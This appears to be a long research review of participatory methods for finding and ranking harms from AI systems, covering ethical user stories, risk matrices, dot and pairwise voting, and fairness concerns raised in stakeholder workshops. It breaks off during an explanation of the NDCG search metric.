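The main empirical work on writing ethics into user stories comes from Finland. In *Making ethics practical*, Halme, Jantunen and colleagues (2024) studied 689 stories in three phases and developed the "ethical user story". It has acceptance criteria, like an ordinary user story, plus an "ethical reference" field that names the relevant part of an ethical framework.

Their framework was ECCOLA, a deck of 21 cards in eight themes that members of the same team had developed. A card on privacy, for example, has questions about whether the system collects personal data, why, and who decides how to use the data. A team picks the cards that matter for its current stage of work. *ECCOLA* (2020), the paper that introduced the deck, describes it as a way to give product owners non-functional user stories about ethics and to get developers talking.

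In the first phase, 15 teams of master's students wrote 298 stories during a six-week project for a real client. Nine teams used some of the ECCOLA cards, and six had cards with ordinary instructions on writing stories. The researchers classified 61% of the ECCOLA teams' stories as mainly about people rather than technology, compared with 31% of the other teams' stories. The ECCOLA teams' stories also scored somewhat higher on INVEST, averaging 61% against 53%. They scored higher on every INVEST criterion except "valuable", and one of the largest differences was in independence.

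The cards had less effect on the topics that students chose. The ECCOLA teams had cards on security, privacy and reliability, yet security came up in 15% of the stories in both groups. Usability was the exception. It came up in 29% of the ECCOLA teams' stories and 9% of the other group's, although none of the cards was specifically about it. So the cards seem to have made students think more about users, but not write more about the risks on the cards.

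These percentages are less reliable than they look. Members of a team share ideas, so the comparison is really between nine teams and six, and two or three keen teams could account for much of the gap. The measure is also questionable, because Halme and colleagues later found that a story about backups or testing could have an ethical motive, and they dropped the idea that an ethical story has to centre on people.

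In the second phase, 27 of the same students worked alone and wrote 137 user stories about a hypothetical system, again with or without ECCOLA. Five evaluators compared the stories with the cards and judged 54 of them to be ethical. A weakness of this method is that a worry that appears on none of the 21 cards does not count as ethical, however serious it is. The students estimated that each story took them 18 minutes on average, and the ethical ones took no longer than the rest. At that speed, a participant might finish four or five stories in a two-hour workshop with introductions and a break.

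The third phase took place in a Finnish maritime project on "smart" port terminals. Three online workshops with a total of 51 people from industry and academia dealt with ship turnaround, truck traffic and passenger flow. The owners of each use case chose the ECCOLA cards, and the participants discussed them in groups and wrote 367 notes. Eight researchers, who also worked as developers on the project, then went through the notes together and turned them into 254 stories. *Implementation of Ethically Aligned Design with Ethical User stories* (2021), an earlier account of the passenger-flow part, says that the process could be considered ad hoc and took shape as the project went on.

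One of the published stories is about a "concerned passenger" in a harbour where an AI system estimates and manages the flow of people. She wants to be sure that the system doesn't store her data unnecessarily, so that nobody can misuse or steal it. The ethical reference is ECCOLA's card on privacy and data. The acceptance criteria require the system to follow the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They also require the operator to tell people about its privacy policy, apply it, and anonymise or destroy identifying data within the legal time limit.

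This improves on a principle such as "respect privacy" because a developer can check whether the system deletes records on time. "Follows the GDPR" is less exact. It mostly repeats the passenger's wish, since the GDPR already forbids collecting more personal data than the purpose requires, and it gives a tester no procedure. Researchers also wrote the story in a passenger's voice, using notes from people working on the terminals. A real passenger might have worried more about the cameras, or about what happens when the system mistakes her for someone else.

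Together, the three phases show that people without a background in ethics can write such stories, and that a deck of cards can influence what they write. They don't show that the stories capture the harms that matter most to decision subjects. Halme and colleagues also had no data on whether anyone implemented the stories from the second and third phases.

### Two ways of handing worries to engineers

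CSIRO, the Australian science agency behind the SEEK workshop, has turned the practice into a short recipe for development teams. *RAI User Story* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI) addresses the problem that ethical principles are too abstract to guide developers. The team or the users answer questions from a card deck, write up the answers as stories and put them in the product backlog. In a related recipe, each story should have acceptance criteria, and in another, the customer can write the acceptance tests before the developers begin.

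Unlike an ordinary discussion, a user story is traceable, so a team can follow it back to the principle behind it and forward to the feature that resulted. The earlier *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) makes the same claim, with the same warning that stories are hard to scale up for larger projects. At 18 minutes each, for example, the port project's 254 stories would take about 76 hours to write, not counting the time to rank them or build anything.

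CSIRO also warns that the writers' personal biases can influence the stories and that a team may miss some concerns. The recipe itself has such a gap. It lists AI users and consumers among the people who might apply it, but its "impacted stakeholders" are developers, data scientists, testers and operators, with no separate entry for people whom a system assesses. Card decks may not fill the gap. *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems* (2025), which is about having language models draft ethics requirements, mentions a survey in which 40 computing students found another deck, the RE4AI guide, practical and good for raising awareness. Those results are encouraging for teaching but give little information about which harms the deck helps people find.

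Researchers at Aston University in Birmingham used drawings of trees instead of user stories. Patelli, Ekárt and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable Urban Mobility*, describe three workshops on an AI system that would recommend routes and policies to travellers, traffic authorities, businesses and policymakers. Seventeen people from these groups attended the first workshop, ten of them members of the public. Participants filled in the trees with a transport problem on the trunk, its causes at the roots, proposed solutions on the branches and the effects as fruit, healthy if good and wormy if harmful. The groups then swapped tables, commented on one another's trees and proposed ways to measure success.

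The organisers translated the trees into a document with 18 requirements. In the second workshop, 12 experts rewrote these to be specific and measurable and designed the system's architecture. In the third, stakeholders saw the changes and could approve, alter or reverse them. Returning to stakeholders is the best feature of the series because they can object when an engineer has misunderstood them, which restores some of the conversation that Jeffries considers essential. However, some of the participants were new, so they were partly checking other people's wishes.

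A requirement can still leave out much of the worry behind it. One that came from a wormy fruit is that the system must cater to everyone, including neurodiverse, elderly, financially vulnerable and technology-averse people. One of its two measures is whether the number of users in each group rises every month. Suppose the number of elderly users grows from 100 to 101 while the total doubles from 10,000 to 20,000. The system meets the target for that group, although the elderly share of users has almost halved. The other measure, a survey of people from each group, is better because it can show whether the recommendations are useful to them.

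The stakeholders thought the system was unlikely to meet this requirement. In their view, the traffic prediction algorithm could do little about inclusion, and the user interface was a better place to deal with it. They also proposed feeding in data on personal circumstances, such as whether a traveller uses a wheelchair. Patelli and colleagues admit that ambiguities in the requirements complicated the experts' work. The series is a good demonstration, but organisers can't use it to choose a format because it did not compare the trees with user stories or any other format.

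### What the format leaves out, and how to repair it

Despite its name, a user story can be about someone who never uses the software. A writer can put "rejected applicant" in the template's first blank as easily as "loan officer". In practice, writers tend to name people close to the project. *How Do Requirements Evolve During Elicitation?* (2022) analyses a set of stories about software for a summer camp. The camp's administrator has 66.0% of the stories, parents have 24.5%, camp workers have 9.4% and the children have none. When analysts later wrote their own stories for the same camp, they gave the workers a larger share than the parents, so the balance depends a good deal on who is writing.

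The simplest fix is to have decision subjects write the stories themselves. Neither the SEEK workshop, where staff wrote for job-seekers, nor the port project tested this. SEEK could easily do so by asking ten job-seekers to write stories about the summariser and comparing them with the fifteen on the staff's board. If the two sets were much the same, organisers could do less recruiting, at least for that kind of system.

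A second limit is that writing a user story takes for granted that there will be a product. A patient could write, "I want the health service to stop scoring me, so that my doctor judges me on what I tell her." This fits the template, but it gives a developer nothing to build. The team will probably offer the patient an opt-out button, which meets one person's wish but doesn't answer the objection to the system. Had the Örebro rail workers used user stories, their demand to halt ISA-KLAR might have led only to new settings in the software. Organisers could keep such objections off the product backlog and put them to the project leader separately, requiring a written answer, though neither Halme and colleagues nor the Aston team tried this.

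Some harms are easier to express as prohibitions, such as "As a patient who rarely sees a doctor, I must not lose a follow-up call because of a score based on a thin record." The matching criterion might be that, given a patient with a thin record, when the practice sorts its call list by score, then she keeps her previous place. This wording stays closer to the harm than the warning did, because it describes what would go wrong and leaves the remedy open. However, testers can check it only for the cases they try, and a call list on which many patients keep their places is no longer sorted by risk. Halme and colleagues note that software engineers have created special types of story for security and usability. They left templates for ethics to future research, so their work does not test the prohibition.

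Structural injustice is the hardest concern to fit into a user story. Patients may have thin records because surgeries close before their shifts end, the bus no longer runs or an earlier doctor didn't believe them. A workshop could write a story for each of these patients, and each story might lead to a sensible feature. But the stories would hide what the patients have in common, and INVEST makes this worse by rewarding stories that stand alone. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (2025) argues that requirements which ignore context may lead to outcomes that conflict with people's values. It proposes a structured map of fairness knowledge to help teams write precise requirements and test them automatically. This is still a plan, and even if carried out it would cover only what the software does.

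The Aston trees show causes better, since participants have to draw the roots before the branches. Organisers could pin user stories to such a tree so that developers see which problems share a cause. They would also need to make sure the tree reaches the developers, because the published extract from the Aston requirements document has columns for each requirement, its measures and how to calculate them, but no column for causes.

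## How does a prioritisation board rank harms, and how far can the ranking be trusted?

The port project produced 254 user stories, more than most teams could act on. Workshops can use a prioritisation board to choose which harms to put first. Participants mark the harms with dots or numbers, and the facilitator applies a rule that turns the marks into a ranking. The rule can matter as much as the participants' opinions, because the same ten people, with the same worries, can rank a different harm first if the rule changes.

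### Four kinds of board

The likelihood-by-impact grid comes from safety engineering and uses the same two ratings that the SPARRA participants gave. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes the grid as a screening tool for deciding which issues to treat first. To rank harms, facilitators often number the steps on each axis from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings. Multiplying likelihood by impact is still common in work on AI. For example, *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risks, defines risk as the probability of a failure times its expected impact.

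Dot voting is quicker. Interoperable Europe's *Dotmocracy*, a European Commission workshop sheet, allows five to ten minutes for a group of up to 25. The group sticks its ideas on a wall, clusters similar ones and removes duplicates. Each person then gets five dots and can spread them out or put all five on one idea. The thumbs-up marks on SEEK's Miro board worked similarly.

Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Dot voting* points out that a dot records a choice but not the reason for it. People who vote late can also see the earlier dots and may follow them. Interoperable Europe addresses this by having everyone write a private ranking on paper first. 18F's *Dot voting*, a US government guide, suggests voting privately on paper if the group is new or has little trust and equity. Private voting is an easy precaution when a care worker would otherwise have to vote in front of her manager.

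On a third kind of board, participants sort requirements into "must have", "should have", "could have" and "won't have this time". The Agile Business Consortium, a non-profit that promotes the method, counts a requirement as a must if the product would be illegal, unsafe or pointless without it. One test is whether the business would stop the release if it learned the night before that the requirement was missing. Musts should take up no more than about 60% of the team's effort, so that the team can drop other requirements if work runs late. This method doesn't rank requirements within each group, but its labels are more specific than "high priority" because the team commits to delivering every must.

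Two of the consortium's rules work against decision subjects. To separate a "should" from a "could", it suggests measuring the pain of leaving a requirement out by business value or by the number of people affected, which puts harms to small groups at a disadvantage. It also says that a requirement is not a must if there is any workaround, even a manual and painful one. Suppose a bank's system wrongly rejects a loan applicant, who can get a human review by waiting on the phone for forty minutes. That counts as a workaround for the bank, even though the applicant has to do the work. Organisers who use this method should ask who would carry out each workaround.

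In pairwise voting, participants see two statements at a time and pick one. *Wiki Surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2015) describes All Our Ideas, a free website for this, where participants can also add statements for later voters to judge. The software estimates how much each person values each statement, using other people's answers to fill in the comparisons that the person never saw. From the difference between two values, it calculates the probability that the person would pick one statement over the other. A statement's score is the average of these probabilities across all participants and rival statements, on a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 50 means that the statement would beat a random rival half the time.

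Pairwise voting prevents people from calling every harm important. It is also hard to manipulate, since the software picks the pairs and voters see the results on a separate screen. The main drawback is the number of comparisons. Seven harms make 21 pairs, which a small group can manage on paper. Thirty harms make 435, so ten people judging 40 pairs each would cast only 400 votes, less than one per pair.

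### Averages and the person at risk

Suppose five job-seekers rate two harms from a hiring tool that scores video interviews. Harm A is that the tool rejects people without giving a reason. Harm B is that it marks down people who stammer. One of the five job-seekers has a stammer.

| | Score from each of the other four | Score from the person who stammers | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
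| Harm A: no reason given | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Harm B: stammerers marked down | 2 × 2 = 4 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 8.2 | 4 |

Harm A ranks first, although harm B has by far the highest single score on the board. Harm B ranks even worse if the facilitator averages the ratings before multiplying them, because its mean rating of 2.6 on each axis gives a score of about 6.8. But if two of the five people stammered and rated it 5 × 5, its mean score would be 12.4 and it would easily rank first. The order therefore depends on whom the organisers happened to invite.

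A team that can fix only one problem might still reasonably choose harm A over harm B, because harm A affects every rejected applicant and therefore more people. However, the mean score depends on who is in the room, not on how many people the tool will affect or how badly.

A misunderstanding may also explain part of the gap. The four may have rated how likely the tool is to mark down any given applicant for stammering, while the fifth rated how likely it is to mark him down, so all five could be right. The facilitator can prevent this by saying beforehand whom the likelihood rating applies to.

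Average scores from a large panel can also hide how much of a risk lies in the worst outcomes. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks in three rounds in late 2025. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses). If organisations took no extra precautions, AI systems with dangerous capabilities had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, and false information had 3.44. But on average the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, compared with 12.8% for false information.

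### Numbers that are only labels

Suppose everyone in a group agrees to put a rare but very severe harm on the second step for likelihood and the fifth for impact, and a moderate harm on the third step for both. Which harm ranks higher still depends on how the facilitator numbers the steps.

| Numbers given to the five steps | Rare, severe harm | Moderate harm | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 3 × 3 = 9 | Rare, severe |
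| 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 2 × 6 = 12 | 4 × 4 = 16 | Moderate |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2 × 16 = 32 | 4 × 4 = 16 | Rare, severe |

All three numberings keep the steps in the right order, and the judgements behind them are the same. But a scale from "very low" to "very high" is ordinal, which means it puts things in order without measuring the distance between them. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that people multiply the numbers that stand for "high risk" and "low severity", though nobody would try to multiply the words. Adding the ratings doesn't solve the problem, because the result still depends on the numbering. With the first numbering, the severe harm scores higher, by 7 to 6, and with the second, the two harms tie at 8.

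If one harm is rated both more likely and more severe than another, it ranks higher however the facilitator numbers the steps on each axis. But if one is more likely and the other is more severe, the ratings alone don't determine the order, and the participants have to decide how much extra likelihood outweighs the extra severity. Leaving the cards where people placed them on the grid lets everyone see that this question is still open. If the facilitator multiplies the ratings instead, the order depends on how the steps happened to be numbered.

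Broad steps also lose information. Krisper retells an example in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. A grid from a US military standard ranks the larger spill higher, although the smaller one adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. AI systems can also cause small, frequent harms that add up. If a benefits chatbot wastes ten minutes for each of 6,000 people a week, the total is 1,000 hours, but a participant who thinks about one claimant will probably rate the impact as 1.

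Krisper would replace such scales with estimates of real quantities and their uncertainty. A workshop can partly do this by asking "Out of 1,000 patients, how many would this happen to in a year?" This question is better when somebody has a basis for answering it, but it wouldn't have made the SPARRA participants' guesses about likelihood more accurate. Impact is even harder to estimate, because harms such as humiliation have no natural unit. Saeri and colleagues tied each level of harm to numbers of deaths, sums of money and descriptions of damage to rights and democracy, but concede that the examples at one level may not be equally bad.

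Engineers have used grids for decades, but Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little research that rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. The Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Risk management* summarises a later review that looked for published studies showing that they do and found none.

### Who merges the cards

In a third example, ten people have one vote each. "No reason given" wins with four votes, while "marks down people who stammer" and "marks down people with strong accents" get three each. The facilitator then merges the last two as duplicates into "penalises the way people speak", which wins by six votes to four.

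Merging the concerns about accents and stammering might be the right decision. If all six people are worried about speech in general, they are a majority who lost only because they split their vote. But if the three who worry about accents don't care much about stammering, and the developers would need a different remedy for each, the facilitator has created a majority for a harm that nobody proposed. The vote counts are the same in both cases, so the facilitator can't tell from them which is true.

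Voting theorists have studied this problem since the 1980s. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, explains that two options are "clones" if every voter ranks them next to each other. Under some voting rules, removing a clone does not affect which of the other options wins. One is instant-runoff voting, in which people rank all the options and the one with the fewest first places drops out each round. In the example, suppose all six people put the two speech harms in their top two places. One of these harms drops out first (they are tied, so it doesn't matter which), its three votes pass to the other, and the other wins by six to four without the facilitator having to merge anything.

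Perfect clones are rare, so Delemazure measures how close two options are to being clones, for instance by the share of voters who don't rank them side by side. Facilitators could check this before merging cards. With seven harms, the average pair is separated in about 71% of rankings, so two harms that only one participant in ten separates are good candidates for merging. Participants may also rank unrelated harms side by side because they find them equally serious, so the facilitator should still ask the people who wrote the cards.

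Changing the voting rule only partly solves the problem. Delemazure proves that with four or more options, removing a near-clone can change the winner even under instant-runoff voting. But in data from Scottish local elections, figure-skating competitions and deliberation experiments, the closer two options were to being clones, the less likely removing one was to change the winner.

Guides to dot voting differ on how far to merge similar notes. Interoperable Europe recommends as few options as possible and warns that a weak idea can win when several similar, stronger ones split the vote. 18F removes only exact duplicates and puts similar notes next to each other. For harms, 18F's approach is safer because it keeps the original wording on the wall. Facilitators who merge cards after a vote should count people rather than dots. If three people vote for the same two speech harms, with one dot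 on each, the merged card has six dots but only three supporters.

### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to show every rating instead of the mean. Between rounds, Saeri and colleagues gave their experts charts of the whole panel's answers, along with the panel's written reasons. In the stammering example, a chart would have four marks at 4 and one at 25, and anyone who saw it would want to know why. This reduces privacy, because in a group of five everybody can guess who gave the 25. A project leader who asked for a ranked list may also be unhappy to get charts instead.

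A board can also show how each group voted. Healthcare Improvement Scotland suggests different coloured stickers for different types of participant, so patients' votes could be blue and nurses' green. *ECHO* uses a matrix instead of an overall list, with a row for each stakeholder and a column for each type of bias. Each cell contains the harms that participants most often chose for that combination, so harms to job-seekers aren't ranked against harms to recruiters. However, popularity still determines which harms appear in each cell. The choices also come from annotators who read short scenarios, with ChatGPT-4 as an additional annotator, so the row for job-seekers doesn't necessarily contain job-seekers' own views.

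Small groups limit both methods. If only one participant stammers, "the view of people who stammer" is one person's view, and that person may not want to speak for others who stammer.

A board can protect severe harms with a rule that applies whatever their average score. The must-have pile has such a rule, since a requirement belongs there if leaving it out would be "unsafe". A workshop could also give any harm that anyone rates 5 for impact ten minutes of discussion and a written answer. Harm B would qualify. The drawback is that participants give up nothing by rating a harm 5. If ten people each protect a different harm, the discussion will take 100 minutes, most of a two-hour session.

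Agile teams have a similar problem when every requirement looks like a must. The Agile Business Consortium suggests starting with everything in the "won't have" pile and asking people to justify moving each item up. It also suggests splitting large requirements. Almost everyone would call "the tool must be fair" a must, but "a person must review every low score for an applicant who says he stammers" is specific enough to discuss. Having to justify each move favours confident speakers, so participants should be able to ask someone else to make their case.

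The consortium's 60% limit shouldn't apply to safety, though. If making a system safe takes 80% of the effort, the team should build a smaller system or delay the release rather than move some of the safety work to a lower-priority pile.

### Two attempts on real questions

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports one of the larger public exercises. In June 2023, the US non-profit asked 1,000 US residents what they wanted to make sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used All Our Ideas to vote on pairs of statements. OpenAI agreed in advance to consider the results and respond. Of the 136 statements in the final pool, the organisers wrote 92 and participants added 44. Participants wrote all of the top five, which is a strong argument for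 letting people add statements.

The top-ranked statement was that people should fully understand AI models and not over-rely on them, with a score of 67. A call for sufficient regulation came second with 66, and a call to scrap regulations came last with 20. The exact order of the top five means little because their scores range only from 63 to 67 and the organisers give no margins of error, but the gap between 67 and 20 is much more convincing.

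The organisers concluded that people want regulation, but the third-lowest statement, with a score of 35, was that AI models are dangerous and need regulating like nuclear weapons. People seem to have liked regulation only when it was described in mild rather than alarming terms. A statement that AI should help people and not hurt them scored 64, although it gives a developer nothing definite to build or test. Pairwise voting probably favours statements like this because hardly anyone objects to them.

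After the vote, the organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories and averaged the scores. Oversight, understanding and governance ranked highest, and misuse was the highest-ranked category of harm. Fairness concerns were mostly in "diversity and inclusion", which came eighth, and "accessibility and who's impacted", which came fourteenth. A category's average depends on how the organisers worded and sorted the statements, and people from a small minority have only a small share of the votes in a representative sample, so the ranking doesn't show that Americans care little about unfair treatment. Separate scores for the groups most at risk would be better evidence.

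The moderation rules the organisers set beforehand also affected the result. They excluded statements that nobody could act on, such as one that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. This made sense for organisers who wanted to find out which risks to develop tests for, but it means the ranking can't show how much support there was for stopping work on AI.

Six participants then met OpenAI at a roundtable. One said people who use GPS no longer memorise routes, and she worried that ChatGPT could weaken critical thinking in the same way. The Collective Intelligence Project published six recommendations in October 2023, including tests for over-reliance and monitoring of AI systems after release. OpenAI agreed that over-reliance needed to be evaluated more thoroughly and expressed general support for the recommendations, but in its published response it mostly described existing work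 and gave no timetable.

A harm's rank can also depend heavily on the question asked. When Saeri and colleagues asked all their experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most, over-reliance and unsafe use came eighth out of 24. When only the experts in each field rated severity, the category came twentieth.

The organisers of a five-day health workshop in Leiden in February 2025 used a ranking to set the agenda. The 37 experts involved included three patient experts. *PREFER-IT*, by Pita Ferreira, Soriano Longarón and colleagues (2026), lists the eight requirements for inclusive health AI developed at the workshop. The researchers don't rank the requirements, but list them in the order of the acronym, from participatory approaches to technical interoperability.

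The ranking came earlier, when the organisers were choosing topics for the five days. They surveyed the participants, found eight themes and wrote 16 statements with help from ChatGPT. The participants added seven more and voted on them in Polis, an online tool that also identifies groups of people with similar opinions. A separate group of patients and members of the public gave its own priorities. The organisers then chose three challenges based on the votes and on criteria they settled after seeing the results. For example, a challenge had to be distinctive, suit several disciplines and reflect the patient group's priorities.

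These criteria are sensible, and the last one protects patients from being outvoted by professionals. But organisers who choose their criteria after a vote can justify almost any selection from the popular options. They could avoid suspicion of doing this, without any drawback, by writing the criteria down before the vote.

Pita Ferreira and colleagues handled dissent well. One participant submitted a statement objecting in principle to using an AI tool to decide which topics matter most. The organisers kept the statement in the vote and published it with the others, though they went on using the tool. Recording an objection like this takes one line, but organisers may treat the record as a sufficient answer.

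### What a weak ranking is good for

A board can still be useful when its numbers are poor, because it shows where people disagree, so the facilitator can ask why. When the man who stammers gives a harm 25 and everyone else gives it 4, he might explain that the tool counts pauses and that he pauses in every sentence. The others might raise their ratings, or reply that the harm is serious but affects few applicants. Either way, the group can write the explanation beside the number for the developers to check.

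When participants disagree about where a harm belongs on the board, it helps to know whether they differ about its likelihood or its impact. The facilitator can ask what data would settle a disagreement about likelihood, but more data may not settle one about impact, because participants may value different things. Saeri and colleagues similarly think that better evidence could in principle settle disagreements about who is exposed to a risk, but that disagreements about who should deal with it are mostly about values.

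Their experts also agreed more at the top of the scale than in the middle. They reached consensus 81% of the time when the panel's median rating was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". If workshops are similar, facilitators can trust the top of a board more than the order of the harms in the middle. The middle harms were also close together in the SPARRA ratings. Reporting three piles (act now, find out more, leave for now) therefore makes more sense than reporting a numbered list. Every harm in the last pile should have a written reason, and the piles should stay open to revision because rankings can shift as people learn more about a system.

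Krisper warns that just talking about risks can make people feel they have achieved something. He adds that years may pass between a rating and the event, and the raters have often left by then. A workshop could guard against this by attaching a prediction and a date to each of its top harms. For the hiring tool, the prediction might be, "Within six months, applicants who stammer will score lower than others with similar qualifications." The employer could then invite applicants to say whether they stammer, and compare the scores.

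## What fairness concerns do participants raise, and do experts miss them?

Workshop participants raise concerns about AI systems that make more mistakes about one group than about others, such as a hiring tool that gives low scores to people who stammer. They also object to who gets the money, how a system portrays people, who set its rules, and sometimes to using AI at all. Researchers have collected these concerns with worksheets, sketches, sticky notes and questionnaires. None of the five main studies asked participants to write user stories or rank harms on a board, so the results show what people worry about more clearly than which worries they would put first.

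### Unequal outcomes

Kiva, the microlending nonprofit, decides which loans lenders see first. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues held three workshops with its employees between December 2024 and June 2025. Each workshop had two to four participants and consisted of two one-hour video calls. In the first call, the employees planned search results for a new lender, about whom Kiva knows nothing. In the second, they planned personalised emails to existing lenders. In both calls, they listed everything that could affect fairness, picked the three most important factors and discussed how favouring each one would affect borrowers, lenders and local lending partners.

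The facilitators then asked which fairness consideration would be the biggest "win" for lenders but the biggest "liability" for borrowers, and the other way round. These are good questions because they rule out answers with no downside for anyone, such as wanting AI to help people. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues don't list the answers, but a trade-off of this kind did come up in the discussions. Recommending familiar types of loan keeps lenders lending, so more borrowers get money overall, but one employee said Kiva can't do this "without privileging some loans over others".

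Some invented figures show how hard the choice can be. Suppose that 900 borrowers want popular types of loan and 100 want unpopular ones.

| Kiva recommends | Popular loans funded | Unpopular loans funded | All loans funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar loans | 880 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 900 of 1,000 |
| A broad mix | 740 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 800 of 1,000 |

Familiar recommendations help 100 more borrowers, but they cut an unpopular borrower's chances from 60% to 20%. Kiva's employees had no figures like these, and none of them could predict how improving one measure of fairness would affect the others.

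Lender conversion, roughly how many visitors become regular lenders, was among the measures they chose most often. More lenders do mean more money for borrowers, but conversion doesn't measure which borrowers get it. Choosing by conversion would probably favour the top row of the table. Kiva would also want this measure for business reasons, and borrowers might have chosen something else. No borrowers or lenders took part because of privacy, language and logistics.

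### Unequal errors

*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-minute session with 16 queer attendees at EurIPS 2025, an AI research conference. They had backgrounds in areas such as language processing, computer vision and AI policy, but no training in auditing. Four groups each examined one imagined system: a therapy chatbot for queer youth, a free chatbot that uses people's intimate disclosures to pick advertisements, a filter that removes "sexually explicit" images, and a project that pays people to label hateful content.

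The groups had 30 minutes to fill in a worksheet that divided harms into content (what a system produces or removes), conduct (the behaviour it encourages), contact (the connections it makes or breaks) and contract (the terms people have to accept). Researchers originally developed these categories for online risks to children.

The group with the image filter worried that it would remove pictures of drag performers and transgender people whatever the context. The labelling group said that annotators who don't know queer culture may label a drag performance or a discussion of queer health as harmful, but let similar heterosexual content pass.

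An overall error rate can easily hide this problem. In another invented example, a filter checks 10,000 harmless images.

| Who posted the images | Harmless images | Wrongly removed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drag performers | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 98 | 1% |
| Total | 10,000 | 158 | 1.6% |

A team that looks only at the overall results sees a fairly accurate filter. Splitting the results by group would reveal the problem, provided the team knows which images come from drag performers. But if annotators had labelled the same 60 images as explicit, the removals would count as correct, and the error rate for drag performers would appear to be zero. Someone would then have to look at the images and disagree with the labels, which people who know drag are well placed to do.

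### Missing or distorted representation

Public schools in Hawaiʻi have to teach Hawaiian language and culture, and many teachers now use AI to prepare lessons. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports on four one-hour workshops in March 2025 with 22 educators at two public elementary schools on Oʻahu. Half of the educators had come across biased output. The facilitators showed them real output from ChatGPT and Gemini, including a maths problem about picking pineapples, a chat with a simulated Captain Cook and a picture of a modern classroom in Hawaiʻi. The educators then sketched tools to help them catch bad output.

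Participants raised five concerns about how AI represents Hawaiʻi: factual errors, shallow references, a Western point of view, too little diversity, and treating Hawaiian culture as something from the past. One teacher had seen ChatGPT mix up two traditional stories about Maui. Others said that pineapples don't represent them and are a reminder of colonisation, and that a problem about taro would suit their pupils better. One group thought the classroom looked like it was from the 1980s. Its pupils all seemed to be Polynesian, although one teacher estimated that about 30% of the pupils at the school were white.

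These teachers wanted more depth in the stories and less uniformity in the pictures, which a developer couldn't achieve just by adding more Hawaiian content. Checking facts against a single correct version wouldn't be enough either, because traditional stories and proverbs vary with the person who passes them on. One group therefore wanted a tool that showed who wrote a source and who had taught the writer. A general-purpose tool that adds citations wouldn't show who the writer's teacher was.

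Kiva's employees had a similar worry about borrowers' photographs. They wanted to protect borrowers' dignity, and photographs help lenders see a borrower as a person. But one employee guessed that lenders who saw three photographs would choose the one with a large, clear smile, and called this unfair. Removing the photographs would eliminate this bias, but it would also make borrowers more anonymous and might discourage lending. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues suggest tracking which features of a photograph affect funding, so that Kiva's staff can at least see how large the bias is.

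### Unfair procedure

People can object to how a decision is made even when they have no complaint about the result. One Kiva employee asked how far Kiva should go in "playing God" by telling lenders which loans have the most impact, rather than letting them decide with search tools. Another proposed rotating loans through the best positions on the site, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. This procedure would be fair because each loan would get the same exposure, but lenders could still prefer the borrower with the smile. A third idea was to ask lenders at the start whether they want Kiva to choose for them.

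Most of this discussion was about how to divide control between Kiva and its lenders. Borrowers would still have little say in how the site presents or orders their requests, and they might well have raised this concern.

The queer attendees looked at procedure from the position of people with little power, and they raised two problems that a more accurate model would not solve. They complained that platforms remove images without explaining which rule was broken, so the person who posted the image can't effectively contest the decision. They wanted a way to report wrong removals and get a prompt answer. In the chatbot scenarios, they objected to terms of service that people can't understand and can refuse only by giving up the service.

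### Objections to using AI at all

Participants traced serious harms in all four scenarios to decisions made before a model is trained, such as what counts as "sexually explicit". Pranav and colleagues take this as support for asking "should we build this?" before asking how. However, the organisers had prompted participants with questions such as "Who decided this problem needs solving?", and acknowledge that the shared worksheet may explain why the groups reached similar conclusions.

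The attendees also qualified their objections. The group with the therapy chatbot thought it could discourage young people from seeking professional help, but accepted that the chatbot might be worth the harms for someone who can't safely see a therapist.

The teachers in Hawaiʻi were interested in refusal for more practical reasons. They mostly wanted to know whether a particular lesson plan was suitable for their class, or whether to use an AI system at all, and they rarely talked about getting AI companies to improve their products. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that an audit should be able to end in a decision not to use AI.

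Workshops probably under-record such objections because of who attends. All but one of the 22 educators had already used AI, and Zhao and colleagues note that teachers who oppose it may have stayed away. Opponents often organise elsewhere. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) describes organised public resistance in the United States to data centres and algorithmic policing tools, and argues that official participation has become good at recording objections without letting them limit what an agency does. If that is right, staying away can be a sensible choice. Organisers could still ask people who decline an invitation why they did so, and report the answers with the workshop's results.

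### High test scores and skewed results

The search-ranking study has the clearest example of a problem that a standard test does not detect. In November and December 2025, 21 people, mostly students and professionals under 35, each attended one of three 2.5-hour workshops at the University of Glasgow. They searched Wikipedia articles for "famous doctor" with two ranking programs. BM25 matches words, and MonoT5 uses a neural network to compare meaning.

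*All Eyes on the Ranker* reports the programs' scores on a common measure of search quality, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). To calculate it, someone first judges how relevant each result is. In the usual version, a result's relevance is divided by the logarithm of its position plus one, so that results near the top count for more. The sum is then divided by the sum for the best possible order:

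NDCG = (sum of relevance ÷ log₂(position + 1)) ÷ (the same sum for the ideal order)

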